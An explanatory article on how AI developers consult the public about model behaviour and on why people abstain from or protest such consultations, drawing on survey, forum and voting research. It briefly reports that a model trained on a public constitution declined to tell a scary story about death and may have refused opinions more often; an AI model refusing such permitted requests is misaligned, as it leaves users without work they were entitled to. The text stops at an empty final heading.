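# What Abstention and Protest Mean When the Public Is Asked How AI Should Behave

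## How is the public asked how AI should behave, and where do people drop out?

Value elicitation is any organised process that asks people how an AI system should behave. Organisers collect votes, rankings, ratings, written statements or discussion, and an AI developer uses the answers to write or revise the rules for its models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran such a process with about 1,000 Americans in 2023. In August 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. In September 2026, Microsoft put a draft code of conduct for its models out for public comment.

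No developer can ask everybody, and many people who are invited never answer. Some lack the time, don't read the language, or don't think the exercise is worth their time. Others refuse because they object to the company or to the question. These people look alike in the finished dataset, since none of them left an answer. A developer that wants to know whether the public supports its rules still has to work out why these people didn't respond.

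### From written rules to a trained model

A specification is the set of written rules or principles that a developer uses to train a model and judge its behaviour. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes two main types of rule. Hard rules apply whatever a user asks, and most are prohibitions, such as those on contributing to a catastrophe or to direct physical harm. Defaults, such as those on tone and objectivity, apply unless a user overrides them. Any OpenAI employee may propose a change to the text, and a broad group from across the company approves the final version.

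The text reaches the model through training. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, each principle is an instruction to choose a certain kind of answer, such as the least threatening one. For each prompt, a grader model picks whichever of two answers better fits the principle. These picks train another model to score answers, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score highly.

Developers also train on human choices directly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual version. People see two answers, A and B, and pick the better one. The developer then gives every answer a score $r$, chosen so that the scores predict the picks as well as possible:

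$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 73 in 100 people prefer A to B, A's score is about one point higher than B's. The method finds the scores by minimising a sum with one term for each recorded comparison, so a person who made no comparisons adds nothing to the sum. The scores still apply to that person. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method has to generalise from a small set of raters to all users.

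Training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow its written rules either. OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind revisions and partly because no training can cover every situation. If the public gets the text changed, the models' behaviour may change late or only slightly.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) give reasons for asking the public that mix two aims, learning what people want and earning the right to decide. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's account of its 2023 experiment, concedes that staff had written Claude's constitution themselves and that developers therefore had an outsized role in choosing its values. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the view that no single institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone, and adds that a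 model's defaults are powerful. CIP, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, considers public input crucial if generative AI is going to shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale. Absence damages the two aims in different ways. If a missing group thinks much as the participants do, the developer has lost little information, but the group can still object that nobody obtained its agreement.

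### Kinds of absence

The terms below come up throughout the subject. The examples all come from one imaginary school that sends parents a form about its phone rules.

| Term | Meaning | At the school |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | Not being in the data, whatever the reason | A parent's view appears nowhere in the results |
| Abstention | Taking part but giving no opinion on an item | A parent returns the form with "no opinion" ticked for smartwatches |
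| Non-response | Being invited and not taking part | The form stays at the bottom of a school bag |
| Capacity absence | Absence caused by lack of time, money, language, access, information or staff | A father who works nights and reads little English never gets to the form |
| Protest absence | Deliberate absence meant to reject the process, its sponsor or its agenda | A mother bins the form because she thinks the head has already decided |
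| Boycott | Protest absence organised by a group | The parents' association tells its members to send nothing back |
| Protest response | An answer inside a survey that rejects the question instead of reporting a preference | A parent writes across the form that the school should hire teachers first |

The categories overlap. Non-response means an unreturned form, which the school can observe, while capacity absence and protest absence are reasons for being absent, which it can't see. Some absent people aren't non-respondents, because nobody sent them a form.

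Self-selection means that the choice to take part shapes the sample, as when the parents who reply are those with strong feelings about phones. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when whether an opinion is missing depends on the opinion itself, even after they account for known traits. Suppose opponents of a phone ban throw away the form more often than supporters of the same age, income and neighbourhood. Weighting the replies by those traits will still underrepresent opponents.

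An AI developer's consultation can lose people or their views at six points. It may not cover some people, may screen them out, or may invite them and get no reply. Participants may pass on some items, moderators may remove what they wrote, and the developer may overrule them in review.

### Collective Constitutional AI, 2023

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives the full design of the experiment that Anthropic ran with CIP. A survey company, PureSpectrum, recruited only US adults, to match the country's adult population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because they relied on PureSpectrum's demographic categories, which did not include it.

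Huang and colleagues then screened people with two questions, one about what they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and one about what news they had read in the past four months. Only those who named generative AI or ChatGPT in both answers passed. Pilots without this filter had produced spam and text unrelated to AI. The researchers assumed that the filter would not bias the sample too much, given that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. That figure offers little reassurance, because it means about two in five Americans had not heard of ChatGPT, and having heard of it is a far lower bar than having recently both read and talked about generative AI. Many of the people screened out were presumably capacity absences who lacked information, and a chatbot may still answer their questions at work or at a benefits office. For communities with little exposure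 to AI, the paper recommends more teaching beforehand.

The paper does not report how many people the filter turned away or how many qualified but never started, so the number who were invited but did not take part is unknown. Data from Polis, the open-source platform that hosted the voting, could help fill part of this gap. According to The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, a data export lists unique visitors separately from voters. The difference would roughly show how many people opened the page and left without voting, but it would not count those who ignored the invitation.

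Participants read statements about how the chatbot should behave and voted "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". The organisers supplied the first 21 statements. After voting on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30, a participant could add new ones. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The paper counts 1,002 participants, but its figure of the two opinion groups that Polis found shows 708 people in one and 386 in the other, a total of 1,094. According to Anthropic's account, its version of the figure reflects the raw data, before the team removed invalid participants and comments. On that reading, the team removed 92 people who had voted, about 8%. The paper also states an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes divided by 1,002 people is about 38. Dividing by 1,094 gives just under 35, so the raw data probably explain this mismatch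 too. Either way, the average is below the 40 votes after which people could finish, according to the on-screen instructions. Some participants must have stopped early or arrived when there was still little to vote on.

People who pass on a statement drop out of that question but stay in the sample. Huang and colleagues interpreted a pass as neutrality or indecision, and did not analyse which statements drew the most passes. Most gaps in the voting record, though, arose because each person saw only a fraction of the statements, not because people passed. If all 1,002 people had voted on all 275 statements that remained after moderation, there would be about 275,000 votes. The actual total is 14% of that.

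Moderation removed 852 of the 1,127 statements, roughly three quarters. CIP did this alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic in advance. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly worded, technically infeasible or about product features, and rewrote statements where it could. The paper doesn't break the 852 down by reason, which matters because deleting an "irrelevant" statement can lose a view that nobody else expressed, whereas deleting a duplicate doesn't. The moderators removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, reasoning that a constitution can't give a model the means to do so. They would probably also have removed a demand that nobody build the chatbot at all, since participants were asked only which rules it should follow.

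The surviving statements went through an aggregation rule, meaning the procedure that turns many people's answers into one result. The researchers used group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the estimated share of each opinion group that agrees with a statement $s$:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. The researchers reached that cut-off by taking the top-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution contained. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the moderated statements fell below the cut-off. These included two opposed statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare.

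Multiplying across groups protects a small group that votes. The group of 386 people counts for as much as the group of 708, and if nobody in one group agrees with a statement, the statement's score falls to about zero. This doesn't protect a group that stayed away, because Polis forms its groups by clustering the votes it has received. A community that cast no votes adds no factor to the product, so a statement it would have rejected outright can still score 0.9.

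After merging similar statements, the team had 75 principles. Anthropic trained two research models the size of Claude Instant, a smaller model of the time, which differed only in whether they used the public's constitution or Anthropic's. The public's principles had visible effects. One favoured the least scary response, and the model trained on it declined to tell a scary story about death. The public model also showed less stereotype bias than the other model on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the two performed about equally in language and mathematics. But on opinion-survey questions, the public model's answers resembled those of real Americans slightly less, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues suspect that it refused to give an opinion more often. They did not directly measure how well either model kept to its principles.

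### OpenAI's collective alignment study and CoVal, 2025–2026

OpenAI recruited more widely, from 19 countries. About a third of its participants lived in the United States, and others lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. OpenAI itself names the English requirement, "and other criteria", as a source of selection bias. In countries where English is a second language, the requirement probably favours people with more schooling. OpenAI doesn't report how many people it invited, so the number who didn't respond is again unknown.

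Each participant worked through 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected because the ideal response might be a matter of opinion, and ranked four possible answers to each. Participants gave reasons, scored ready-made criteria for a good answer and could write their own criteria. They did not review the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

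The 80% figure measures how often participants agreed with one model's reading of the Model Spec, not how many people endorse the Spec itself. OpenAI warns that the ranker's earlier training on human preference data probably influenced that reading. The average also doesn't show how disagreement is spread. Everyone might have differed from the ranker one time in five, or most people might have nearly always agreed with it while a minority rarely did. The gaps OpenAI found clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

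Researchers and a reasoning model drafted changes to the Spec based on the largest gaps. They concentrated on preferences that participants shared, so a preference that only a few people held had little chance of becoming a proposal. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against its safety policy, product changes already under way and risks not visible in the data, such as mass political manipulation. It adopted some changes, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. People whom OpenAI overruled in review had done everything it asked, and they still count among the 1,000. The company had a fair argument for filtering the proposals, since participants judged answers in isolation and might favour permissive rules on erotica without thinking about children's safety. But it did not take the final proposals back to participants, so nobody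 knows whether they would have accepted the trade-off.

In January 2026, OpenAI used the same material again for *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of the participants' criteria. AI classifiers discarded criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, which left around 15,000 for 986 prompts. The full version keeps criteria that conflict with one another. The core version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant perspectives in the pool. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion that calls for the Islamic context of the practice and another that rules out religious commentary unless the user wants it. Neither is in the core version, so a developer who used only that version would not learn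 of the dispute.

Hitzig and colleagues recruited again to test the criteria on new answers. Of the original 1,000 participants, 685 returned, and 297 new people from 31 countries joined them. The response rate can't be calculated because the researchers don't report how many of the original participants they invited back. The newcomers provide a partial check on whether the criteria merely suited the people who wrote them. In both cohorts, people preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. However, the newcomers had also chosen to take part, and the researchers list opt-in selection among the study's limits.

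### Microsoft's draft code, September 2026

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), published on 14 September, announced a public consultation on a finished draft of the code of conduct for the company's MAI models. Woollacott (2026) reported the next day in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company was looking for feedback on its principles.

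A general call for comments loses people at different points than a survey does. It sets no quotas for age or region and doesn't screen people on whether they have read about ChatGPT, but they must hear about it, get through a policy document and write a reply, which is easier for an organisation with paid staff than for someone with a free half-hour. A survey company could publish how many people it approached, but an open call has no invitation list, so its non-respondents are everyone who didn't write, including the great majority who never knew that Microsoft had asked.

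## Why do people and groups stay away?

Anthropic and OpenAI did not report how many people ignored their invitations, let alone why. The evidence from politics is better, because researchers have asked people who skipped a citizens' forum or a public debate why they did. Most of their reasons probably apply to surveys about AI too, but the share of people giving each reason won't be the same, because a forum takes a day or more and a survey about a chatbot takes perhaps half an hour.

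### Three Belgian citizens' forums

Jacquet (2017), in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, interviewed 34 people who had been randomly selected for one of three forums in Belgium and had declined the invitation. The G1000 was a national one-day event in 2011 on social security, immigration and the redistribution of wealth. The G100 gave residents of one municipality a weekend in 2014 to plan its future. The Climate Citizens Parliament met over three weekends in 2015 at the invitation of a provincial government. About 3% of those contacted for each forum accepted. For the G100, volunteers rang 115 numbers and three people came.

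The organisers had already dealt with many practical obstacles. They covered travel, food and hotels, arranged childcare, and offered lifts to people who couldn't come alone. However, they did not advertise payment for people's time.

Jacquet found six reasons and recorded whether each came up more or less than ten times. The last column below is a separate judgement about which kind of absence each reason is closest to. "Low expected value" means someone could take part and has no objection in principle, but doesn't think it is worth the effort.

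| Reason | What people said | How often | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private life comes first | Weekends are for family, rest or running a business | Often | Low expected value |
| Feeling unqualified | Politics is for specialists, or the topic is beyond them | Less often | Capacity |
| Dislike of public meetings | They don't like groups, or fear that others will judge them | Less often | Capacity |
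| Schedule clash | They had a wedding, a class, work or a relative in hospital | Often | Capacity |
| Political alienation | Politicians never listen, and consultation is manipulation | Less often | Protest |
| No likely impact | The forum has no means of influencing anything | Often | Low expected value |

Several of these placements are doubtful. A mother of three said that family came first at weekends because she and her husband barely saw each other during the week. Her lack of time suggests a capacity absence, but free childcare would not have helped, since she wanted to spend the weekend with her children. People who feel unqualified may know as much as those who attend. One construction worker said he would give his opinion on a new roundabout but not on how to organise social security, so he might have attended if the question had been narrower.

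Some people who dislike meetings will take part in other ways. One woman turned down the climate forum because she couldn't face other people's judgement, yet she often signed online petitions. An AI developer's online survey would probably lose fewer people for this reason than a meeting would.

Political alienation comes closest to protest, though it also includes a feeling of powerlessness, and someone who believes that nothing can change has little reason to spend a Saturday taking part. The alienated interviewees were rejecting politics in general more than a particular organiser. Private citizens had set up the G1000 and the G100 independently of the state, but these interviewees assumed that the political system was behind them. If some people feel the same way about technology companies, a non-profit partner such as CIP may not win them over. The complaint about impact is more specific.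 A businessman looked up the G1000 online, saw no way for it to influence anyone, and decided not to attend, though a clearer plan might have changed his mind.

The interviews can't show how common each reason is in the population. Many people gave more than one reason, and only 56.7% of the refusers whom Jacquet contacted agreed to talk. Those who hung up may well have included the most hostile.

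### Trust in Switzerland and protest in France

The complaint about impact can be tested in the Swiss canton of Glarus, where citizens can attend assemblies that make binding decisions on local laws and budgets. Turnout is still only 4 to 5%. For *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies*, Kübler and Rochat surveyed 2,710 citizens of three Glarus municipalities in 2020. Average trust in local government was 5.7 out of 10 among those who had never attended in the previous five years and 5.9 among those who nearly always attended, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two groups differed much more in interest, with 42% of those who never attended interested in local politics, against 95% of the regulars.

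Kübler and Rochat conclude that abstention does not equal mistrust of government. That is true on average, but a small group could still have a serious grievance. Only 30% of the people invited returned the questionnaire, and because the canton's chancellery sent the invitations, anyone who mistrusted the authorities had a reason to ignore it too.

Distrust was much more prominent in the Paris banlieues, the poor and densely populated outskirts where many families have roots in former French colonies. At the end of 2018, President Emmanuel Macron responded to the Yellow Vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax, by announcing a national consultation called the Great Debate. It produced more than 10,000 local meetings and almost two million online contributions, but people in the banlieues took little part. In February and March 2019, while the Debate was still under way, researchers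 interviewed seven residents who had not taken part and held a focus group with eight more.

Almost all the residents thought the government was using the Debate to regain legitimacy, and some said that joining in would strengthen the people who dominated them. Many also felt that the Debate excluded people like themselves, which residents of European origin tended to blame on poverty and those of African origin on racism. Residents also objected to the four themes the government had chosen (the environment, tax, public services and democracy), which they thought answered the Yellow Vests' complaints and left no place for their own demands, such as better housing, safer neighbourhoods and more jobs. Finally, they disliked that local officials could choose the topics and lead the discussion.

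Staying away because of the government's motives or its agenda is protest absence. The complaint about format is partly about low expected value. One resident said emailing the organisers would have been possible but would have changed nothing. None of the fifteen said they had been too busy or felt unqualified, the reasons that had come up in Belgium. However, the researchers found them through leaders of local associations, and anyone too busy for the Debate would probably have been too busy for a two-hour focus group. The interviews show that some residents stayed away in protest, but they can't show that protest explains most of the absence.

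The objection about legitimacy also applies to AI consultations. A participant who votes against every proposed rule still counts among the people the developer says it consulted. People who believe the consultation exists to make the developer look accountable can avoid contributing to that only by staying out.

### Reading silence as refusal

The banlieue residents could explain their reasons when asked. In *On reading non-participation as refusal*, Meziant (2023) argues that silence can be deliberate even when nobody says so. She spent nearly two years as a volunteer and researcher at a charity in north-east England that gave migrants free music lessons. The charity wanted asylum seekers to help run it, but few did, and its members put this down to a lack of resources or interest.

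One of the two kinds of refusal Meziant describes is noncompliance, which means staying in a group without following its rules. During the 2020 lockdown, members of a guitar class used its WhatsApp group to share jokes and news. When the tutor asked them to post only about guitar, one member asked what the problem was and another, Abel, answered "No." Abel later told Meziant that the group belonged to its members. Because he stayed in the group, his answer resembles a protest response more than an absence.

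The other kind is departure. Abel had attended the charity's meetings for a while, but he felt that asylum seekers were there as tokens. "All we get is free coffee," he said, and he stopped going. He still valued the music sessions, so an attendance list for those would not have shown that he had given up on the meetings.

The charity's only formal channel for comments was a suggestion box, and people almost never used it. Meziant once requested guitar cases on behalf of a student who wasn't comfortable writing in English. The tutor replied that providing cases would lead to theft. Someone who saw only the empty box might have concluded that everybody was content.

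The explanation for Abel's departure is well supported because he gave it himself. The wider argument depends more on interpretation. Meziant chose not to hold formal interviews with asylum seekers because researchers can act as if they are entitled to such people's knowledge. She relied instead on walks, workshops, messages and field notes. She also warns of the danger of treating everything as political.

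Zong and Matias (2023), in *Data Refusal From Below*, cover a wider range of cases. They define refusal as saying no to how someone collects or uses data, and rejecting the collector's processes, goals or authority. They describe every refusal along four dimensions, which Zong (2024), in *Designing for Participation and Power in Data Collection and Analysis*, illustrates with real cases:

- Autonomy concerns whose interests the refusal protects. One person can opt out of a dataset, whereas members of Salus Coop, a health-data cooperative, set common terms for any researcher who wants their data.
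- Time concerns whether people act after a harm or before it. People in Illinois sued IBM after it had used their photos in a facial recognition dataset. In 2019, San Francisco barred its own agencies from using the technology, which prevents future harm.
- Power is the extent to which the refusal can change anything. IBM offered to remove photos on request, but people had to send it a precise copy of each one, and the company would not tell them which it held.
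- Cost is what the refuser gives up. The sociologist Janet Vertesi hid her pregnancy from advertisers by paying in cash and running her own servers, and she lost contact with some relatives along the way.

These dimensions help explain why protest is hard to see in a consultation on AI. Closing the browser tab takes an individual no effort, but it has almost no power because the developer can't tell whether the person refused or the invitation went to spam. A group that publicly rejects the survey and writes its own rules for chatbots has more power, but it needs staff and time. Groups without those resources may object just as strongly but show up in the data as ordinary non-response.

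Zong built the framework from academic and press accounts of people who had already shown they were refusing. It is useful for comparing known refusals but doesn't provide a way to tell whether an unexplained absence is a refusal.

### Silence that is not a protest

Outsiders who expect resistance can mistake silence for it. Ballangé (2025), in *Addressing Self-Exclusion in Upscaled Mini-Publics*, studied people who wanted to speak and didn't. In 2021 and 2022, the European Union brought together 800 randomly selected citizens, in panels of 200, to discuss its future. Ballangé observed six panel sessions and interviewed ten participants in depth. Some stayed quiet because they felt they had no right to an opinion in such company, and others because they thought they knew too little. A former mine worker said he lacked the information to form an opinion on a topic he hadn't chosen. A 16-year-old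 said she would have shared her opinion if she had known more.

These people had accepted the invitation, and the ones Ballangé quotes blamed their own nerves or ignorance. An observer who took their silence for a rejection of the European Union would have been wrong, and would have missed the remedies Ballangé proposes, such as a short guide to how the EU works and extra preparation for people who know least about it. Simply urging quiet people to speak could backfire. One young woman said that her facilitator was kind but kept asking her to contribute, which made her panic.

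Zong notes that technology designers often assume people who don't use a product will start once it gets better. A developer that makes this mistake with a consultation will shorten the survey, translate it, and send it again to people who object to the company itself.

### Why the two kinds mix

Exclusion can turn into refusal. *Data Refusal in Conversation with List Projects 31* (Zong, 2025) describes how the Canadian government had systematically left First Nations groups out of its health surveys, which may have reduced their access to resources it allocated using the data. The groups eventually designed and ran their own survey, and told the government they wanted to be understood through that data. In a national dataset, their earlier exclusion and their later rejection of the government's way of collecting data could look like the same gap.

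The Great Debate interviews suggest a similar process in individuals. Residents who expected nothing from the Debate cited earlier meetings with politicians, who shook hands at election time and then did nothing. Someone who has had several such experiences may stop opening invitations, and then a translation or a later deadline would not help.

People also give reasons that are easier to say aloud. Some of the Belgians with a schedule clash told Jacquet they were glad of an easy excuse and had other reasons for declining, while others were disappointed to miss the forum. A form with a box for "not available on that date" would not have distinguished the two groups.

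Even an honest person may not have a single true reason for staying away. Suppose a night-shift worker would spend up to 20 minutes on a consultation run by a company she trusted, but only five on one run by a company she didn't. If the consultation takes 15 minutes and she distrusts the company, she stays away. She would take part if it took five minutes or if she trusted the organiser, so her absence is due to both limited capacity and protest.

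### Telling them apart

Follow-up interviews give the most detail. Jacquet let people choose the time and place, and told them the organisers had not sent anyone to recruit them. That is probably part of why more than half agreed to an interview, when only 3% had accepted the invitation to the forum. A developer would do well to copy this approach and have someone independent ask the questions, since a person who distrusts the company is unlikely to speak openly to its staff. Interviews are slow, though, and they still miss people who refuse every contact.

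A cheaper method is to let people give a reason when they decline. Jacquet cites an American study by Neblo and colleagues (2010) in which people with little interest in taking part in a discussion event picked their reasons from a list. The most common were not knowing enough, being too busy, disliking conflict, and expecting no binding decision. The Belgian interviews show that such labels can hide different reasons. "Too busy" covered both people with a scheduling conflict and people who preferred to be at home. None of those who doubted the forum's impact had expected it to make policy directly, but they wanted some assurance that its message would reach the wider public. The list also has to include an objection to the organiser or the agenda, or protest can't appear in the results. Even then, the method misses people who never open the invitation.

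A public declaration is strong evidence of why a group stayed away, especially if the group announced its reasons before the results came out. Most declarations come from organised groups, though, and a leader's statement doesn't prove that every absent member agrees. The lack of a declaration proves little, because people may find it risky to complain openly. The asylum seekers in Meziant's study, for example, were under pressure to seem grateful.

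The remaining test is to change the consultation and see who takes part. An organiser could randomly assign invitees to the usual version, a shorter version offered in more languages, or one with a different agenda. If participation rises only with the easier version, lack of capacity was probably the main obstacle. If it rises only with the new agenda, people either objected to the old one or found it pointless.

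Kübler and Rochat tested something close to this in a survey. They showed respondents pairs of imaginary assemblies and asked which one they would rather attend, varying the main agenda item, the length, the timing and other features. Respondents were less likely to choose longer meetings, or meetings where the main item was the annual accounts rather than tax, land use or the communal constitution. Both patterns also held among the people least likely to attend. But respondents had to pick one of the two assemblies and couldn't choose to stay at home, and their answers may differ from what they would actually do. A weightier agenda also attracts people who never had an objection, so to detect protest, the organiser would have to add the item that the objectors had asked for. In an AI consultation, that might be whether the company should build the system at all.

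Organisers can vary the sponsor too. Kübler and Rochat report an earlier experiment by Abbott and Touchton (2023) on participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. People were more interested in taking part when a non-partisan body outside government started the process than when the mayor's office did. The alienated Belgians, by contrast, were indifferent to who was in charge. If participation does not rise after all these changes, protest may still be the reason, because people who think the outcome is already fixed have little reason to trust a new agenda or sponsor.

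## When does taking part cost more than it is worth?

The choice between answering an invitation and ignoring it resembles the choice between voting and staying home, which economists have studied since Anthony Downs's work of 1957. Downs treated voting as something people do when they expect to gain more than it costs them. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook extended the calculation in 1968. In their version, a person takes part if

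$$pB + D > C$$

Here $p$ is the probability that taking part changes the result, and $B$ is how much better off the person would be if it did. $C$ is what the person gives up to take part, mostly time and effort. $D$ is whatever the person gains from taking part regardless of the result, such as the satisfaction of doing a citizen's duty. Without $D$, the formula has trouble explaining why millions of people vote in national elections, since one vote almost never decides the result and $pB$ is therefore close to zero.

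$D$ can explain any outcome, because we can always infer afterward that it was large for someone who voted and small for someone who didn't. A 2006 retrospective on the 1968 article, with the same title, *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, concedes that adding $D$ raised the question of whether the theory had made rationality a tautology. The formula makes testable predictions only if researchers measure its parts separately, and Sanders (2018) points out that Riker and Ordeshook's own test left out the cost term. The formula is still a good way to sort remedies by the term they change. For example, a translation lowers $C$, while a commitment to act on the answers raises $p$.

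### One person and one charity

Suppose a developer invites Maria to a half-hour online survey with 1,000 other people. She values her free time at $15 an hour, so $C$ is $7.50. The developer will adopt a rule about medical advice if more than half of the participants support it, and Maria would gain $200 from the rule. Her vote decides the outcome only if the others split 500 to 500. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of a tie is about 2.5%, and $pB$ is $5. If each has a 55% chance of supporting the rule, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 6,000, and $pB$ is 3 cents.

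Few AI surveys work like this, though. OpenAI drafted changes to its Model Spec based on where it differed most from people's rankings, so no single vote could have tipped the result. *Voting as communicating* (McMurray, 2017) argues that the usual calculation about decisive votes doesn't apply when every vote has a marginal influence on policy, and extends the point to letters and petitions. The value of Maria's answer then depends on how far it moves the result and what that movement is worth to her. If the developer averages about 1,000 answers, hers contributes a thousandth of the average. If moving the whole average to her view would be worth $200 to her, her answer is worth 20 cents, or 10 cents if there is an even chance that the developer ignores the survey.

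Some participants have more influence than this suggests. Anthropic's 2023 experiment collected about 139 votes for each statement that survived moderation. If votes were spread evenly, the smaller opinion group cast about 49 of them. If 39 of those 49 people agreed with a statement, one more person agreeing would raise the group's support by 0.4 percentage points, while one more disagreeing would lower it by 1.6. An extra dissenter therefore had about four times the influence of an extra supporter on a widely supported statement near the cut-off.

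Even so, Maria has little reason to answer if she thinks only of herself, but much more if she cares about other people who use the chatbot. Suppose there are 10 million of them and she values the improvement at one cent for each. The whole change is then worth $100,000 to her. A thousandth of that is $100, or $50 after halving it for the risk that the developer ignores the survey. An unpaid survey will therefore tend to attract people who are public-spirited or enjoy the subject.

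Suppose a charity with four staff helps blind people use their phones. A company gives the public 30 days to comment on its draft rules, the same period Canada allowed in a national AI consultation. The charity needs six working days to read the draft, ask its members, write a reply and get its trustees' approval. At $250 a day, that costs $1,500 and takes more than a quarter of one employee's working month. The charity wants a rule that chatbots must describe images fully, which would be worth $20,000 to its members. It puts the chance that its letter will secure the rule at 5%, so $pB$ is $1,000. Being on record and staying in touch with the company are worth another $200. The total is $300 less than the cost, so the charity doesn't reply, although it has far more at stake than Maria and a far better chance of changing something.

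Either a $400 grant or an increase in the chance of success from 5% to 7% would reverse the decision. But if the trustees meet only every two months, neither would help without a longer deadline. The charity also has less reason to reply if a bigger organisation is already making the same point, because the charity's letter is less likely to change the outcome.

$p$ is hard for any outside group to estimate. According to *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), AI governance frameworks rarely include a concrete mechanism that ties community input to changes in a system. The charity may have no record of what happened to earlier submissions, in which case 5% is a guess.

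### Silence as delegation

The cost of taking part can't fully explain silence, because people also leave questions blank when answering would take almost no time or effort. In the 1994 Illinois elections, 3,106,566 people voted for governor, but only 2,144,200 voted on a state constitutional amendment that appeared first on the same ballot. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) explains that people who abstain this way could be acting sensibly even if they have an opinion, because an uninformed person's vote is most likely to decide the outcome when it is wrong.

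For example, three voters must decide whether a chatbot keeps its present rule on drug doses or adopts a new one. All three want whichever rule leads to fewer overdoses. Cara, a poisons specialist, knows which rule that is. Ana and Ben don't, but think there is a 90% chance it is the present one.

- If Ana and Ben both vote for the present rule, it wins whatever Cara does. The group chooses correctly 90% of the time.
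- If Ana votes for the present rule and Ben abstains, Ana's vote makes no difference when the present rule is better, because Cara votes for it too. When the new rule is better, Ana and Cara tie, and a coin toss picks the wrong rule half the time. The group chooses correctly 95% of the time.
- If Ana and Ben both abstain, Cara decides alone and the group always chooses correctly.

Ana's vote can change the result only if Cara has voted for the new rule, which Cara does only when the new rule is better. So Ana does best to abstain, even though she is 90% sure of her opinion. Voting against her opinion wouldn't help, because if Ben did the same, they would outvote Cara whenever the present rule was better.

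This logic also holds when a developer averages answers instead of following the majority. In *The Marginal Voter's Curse*, Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray (2014) give the example of a better option with three of five votes, or 60%. One mistaken vote cuts its share to 50%, and a correct vote then raises it only to 57%, or four of seven. Because one correct vote doesn't fully offset one mistaken vote, uninformed people in their model abstain even more under averaging than under majority rule.

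There is good laboratory evidence that people behave roughly like this. For *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005) put Princeton students in groups of seven and had them vote on which of two jars the experimenter had chosen. Each student had a one-in-four chance of learning which jar it was, and everyone earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong. When both jars were equally likely, 91% of uninformed students abstained. The researchers then had a computer cast extra votes, always for the first jar. With two such votes, abstention among the uninformed fell to 51%, and with four it fell to 19%. Most of the uninformed students who now voted chose the second jar, which cancelled out the computer's votes and left the decision to the informed students.

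Evidence from elections supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. *Do Voters Trust Other Voters?* (McMurray, 2025) uses surveys from American presidential elections between 1948 and 2020, in which interviewers rated how well informed each person seemed. Among equally informed people, those with better-informed peers voted less. If a tenth of the voters in someone's state went from poorly to highly informed, that person would be about 3 percentage points less likely to vote. The comparison adjusts for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year, but other things that affect turnout may have changed in a state at the same time as its voters' knowledge.

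People who abstain from an AI consultation for this reason are content to let others decide, and a developer that pressed them to guess would get a worse answer. But this depends on the people who do vote sharing their aims. Suppose Cara works for a company that would profit from the new rule and votes for it whatever the evidence says. If Ana and Ben abstain, they get the better rule only 10% of the time, compared with 90% if they vote on their hunch.

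Many disputes about AI behaviour are about aims, such as whether a chatbot should put individual liberty above collective welfare. A person who rejects the majority's priorities gains nothing from the majority being well informed. On a question of fact, such as whether a warning on a medical answer prevents overdoses, someone who doesn't know can reasonably leave it to a pharmacist. But expertise is uneven, and someone who reads about AI every day may know very little about what happens when a chatbot misadvises a person claiming disability benefits.

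Delegation can go wrong even when aims overlap, because invitees don't know who else will answer. In 2023, OpenAI gave $100,000 each to ten teams testing ways for the public to help set AI's rules. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that some teams found participants recruited online leaned more optimistic about AI, and that the more optimistic participants were more supportive of how the models behaved. A worried person who relies on others to answer may therefore be relying on people who are less worried than the public.

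A developer could test whether people skip questions to delegate them to specialists by telling a random half of participants that specialists are also answering. McMurray reasons that other voters' knowledge should make no difference to someone whose interests conflict with theirs. So if the people who are told skip more questions, they are probably deferring to the specialists. Otherwise, people are probably skipping for another reason.

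### Refusal as bargaining

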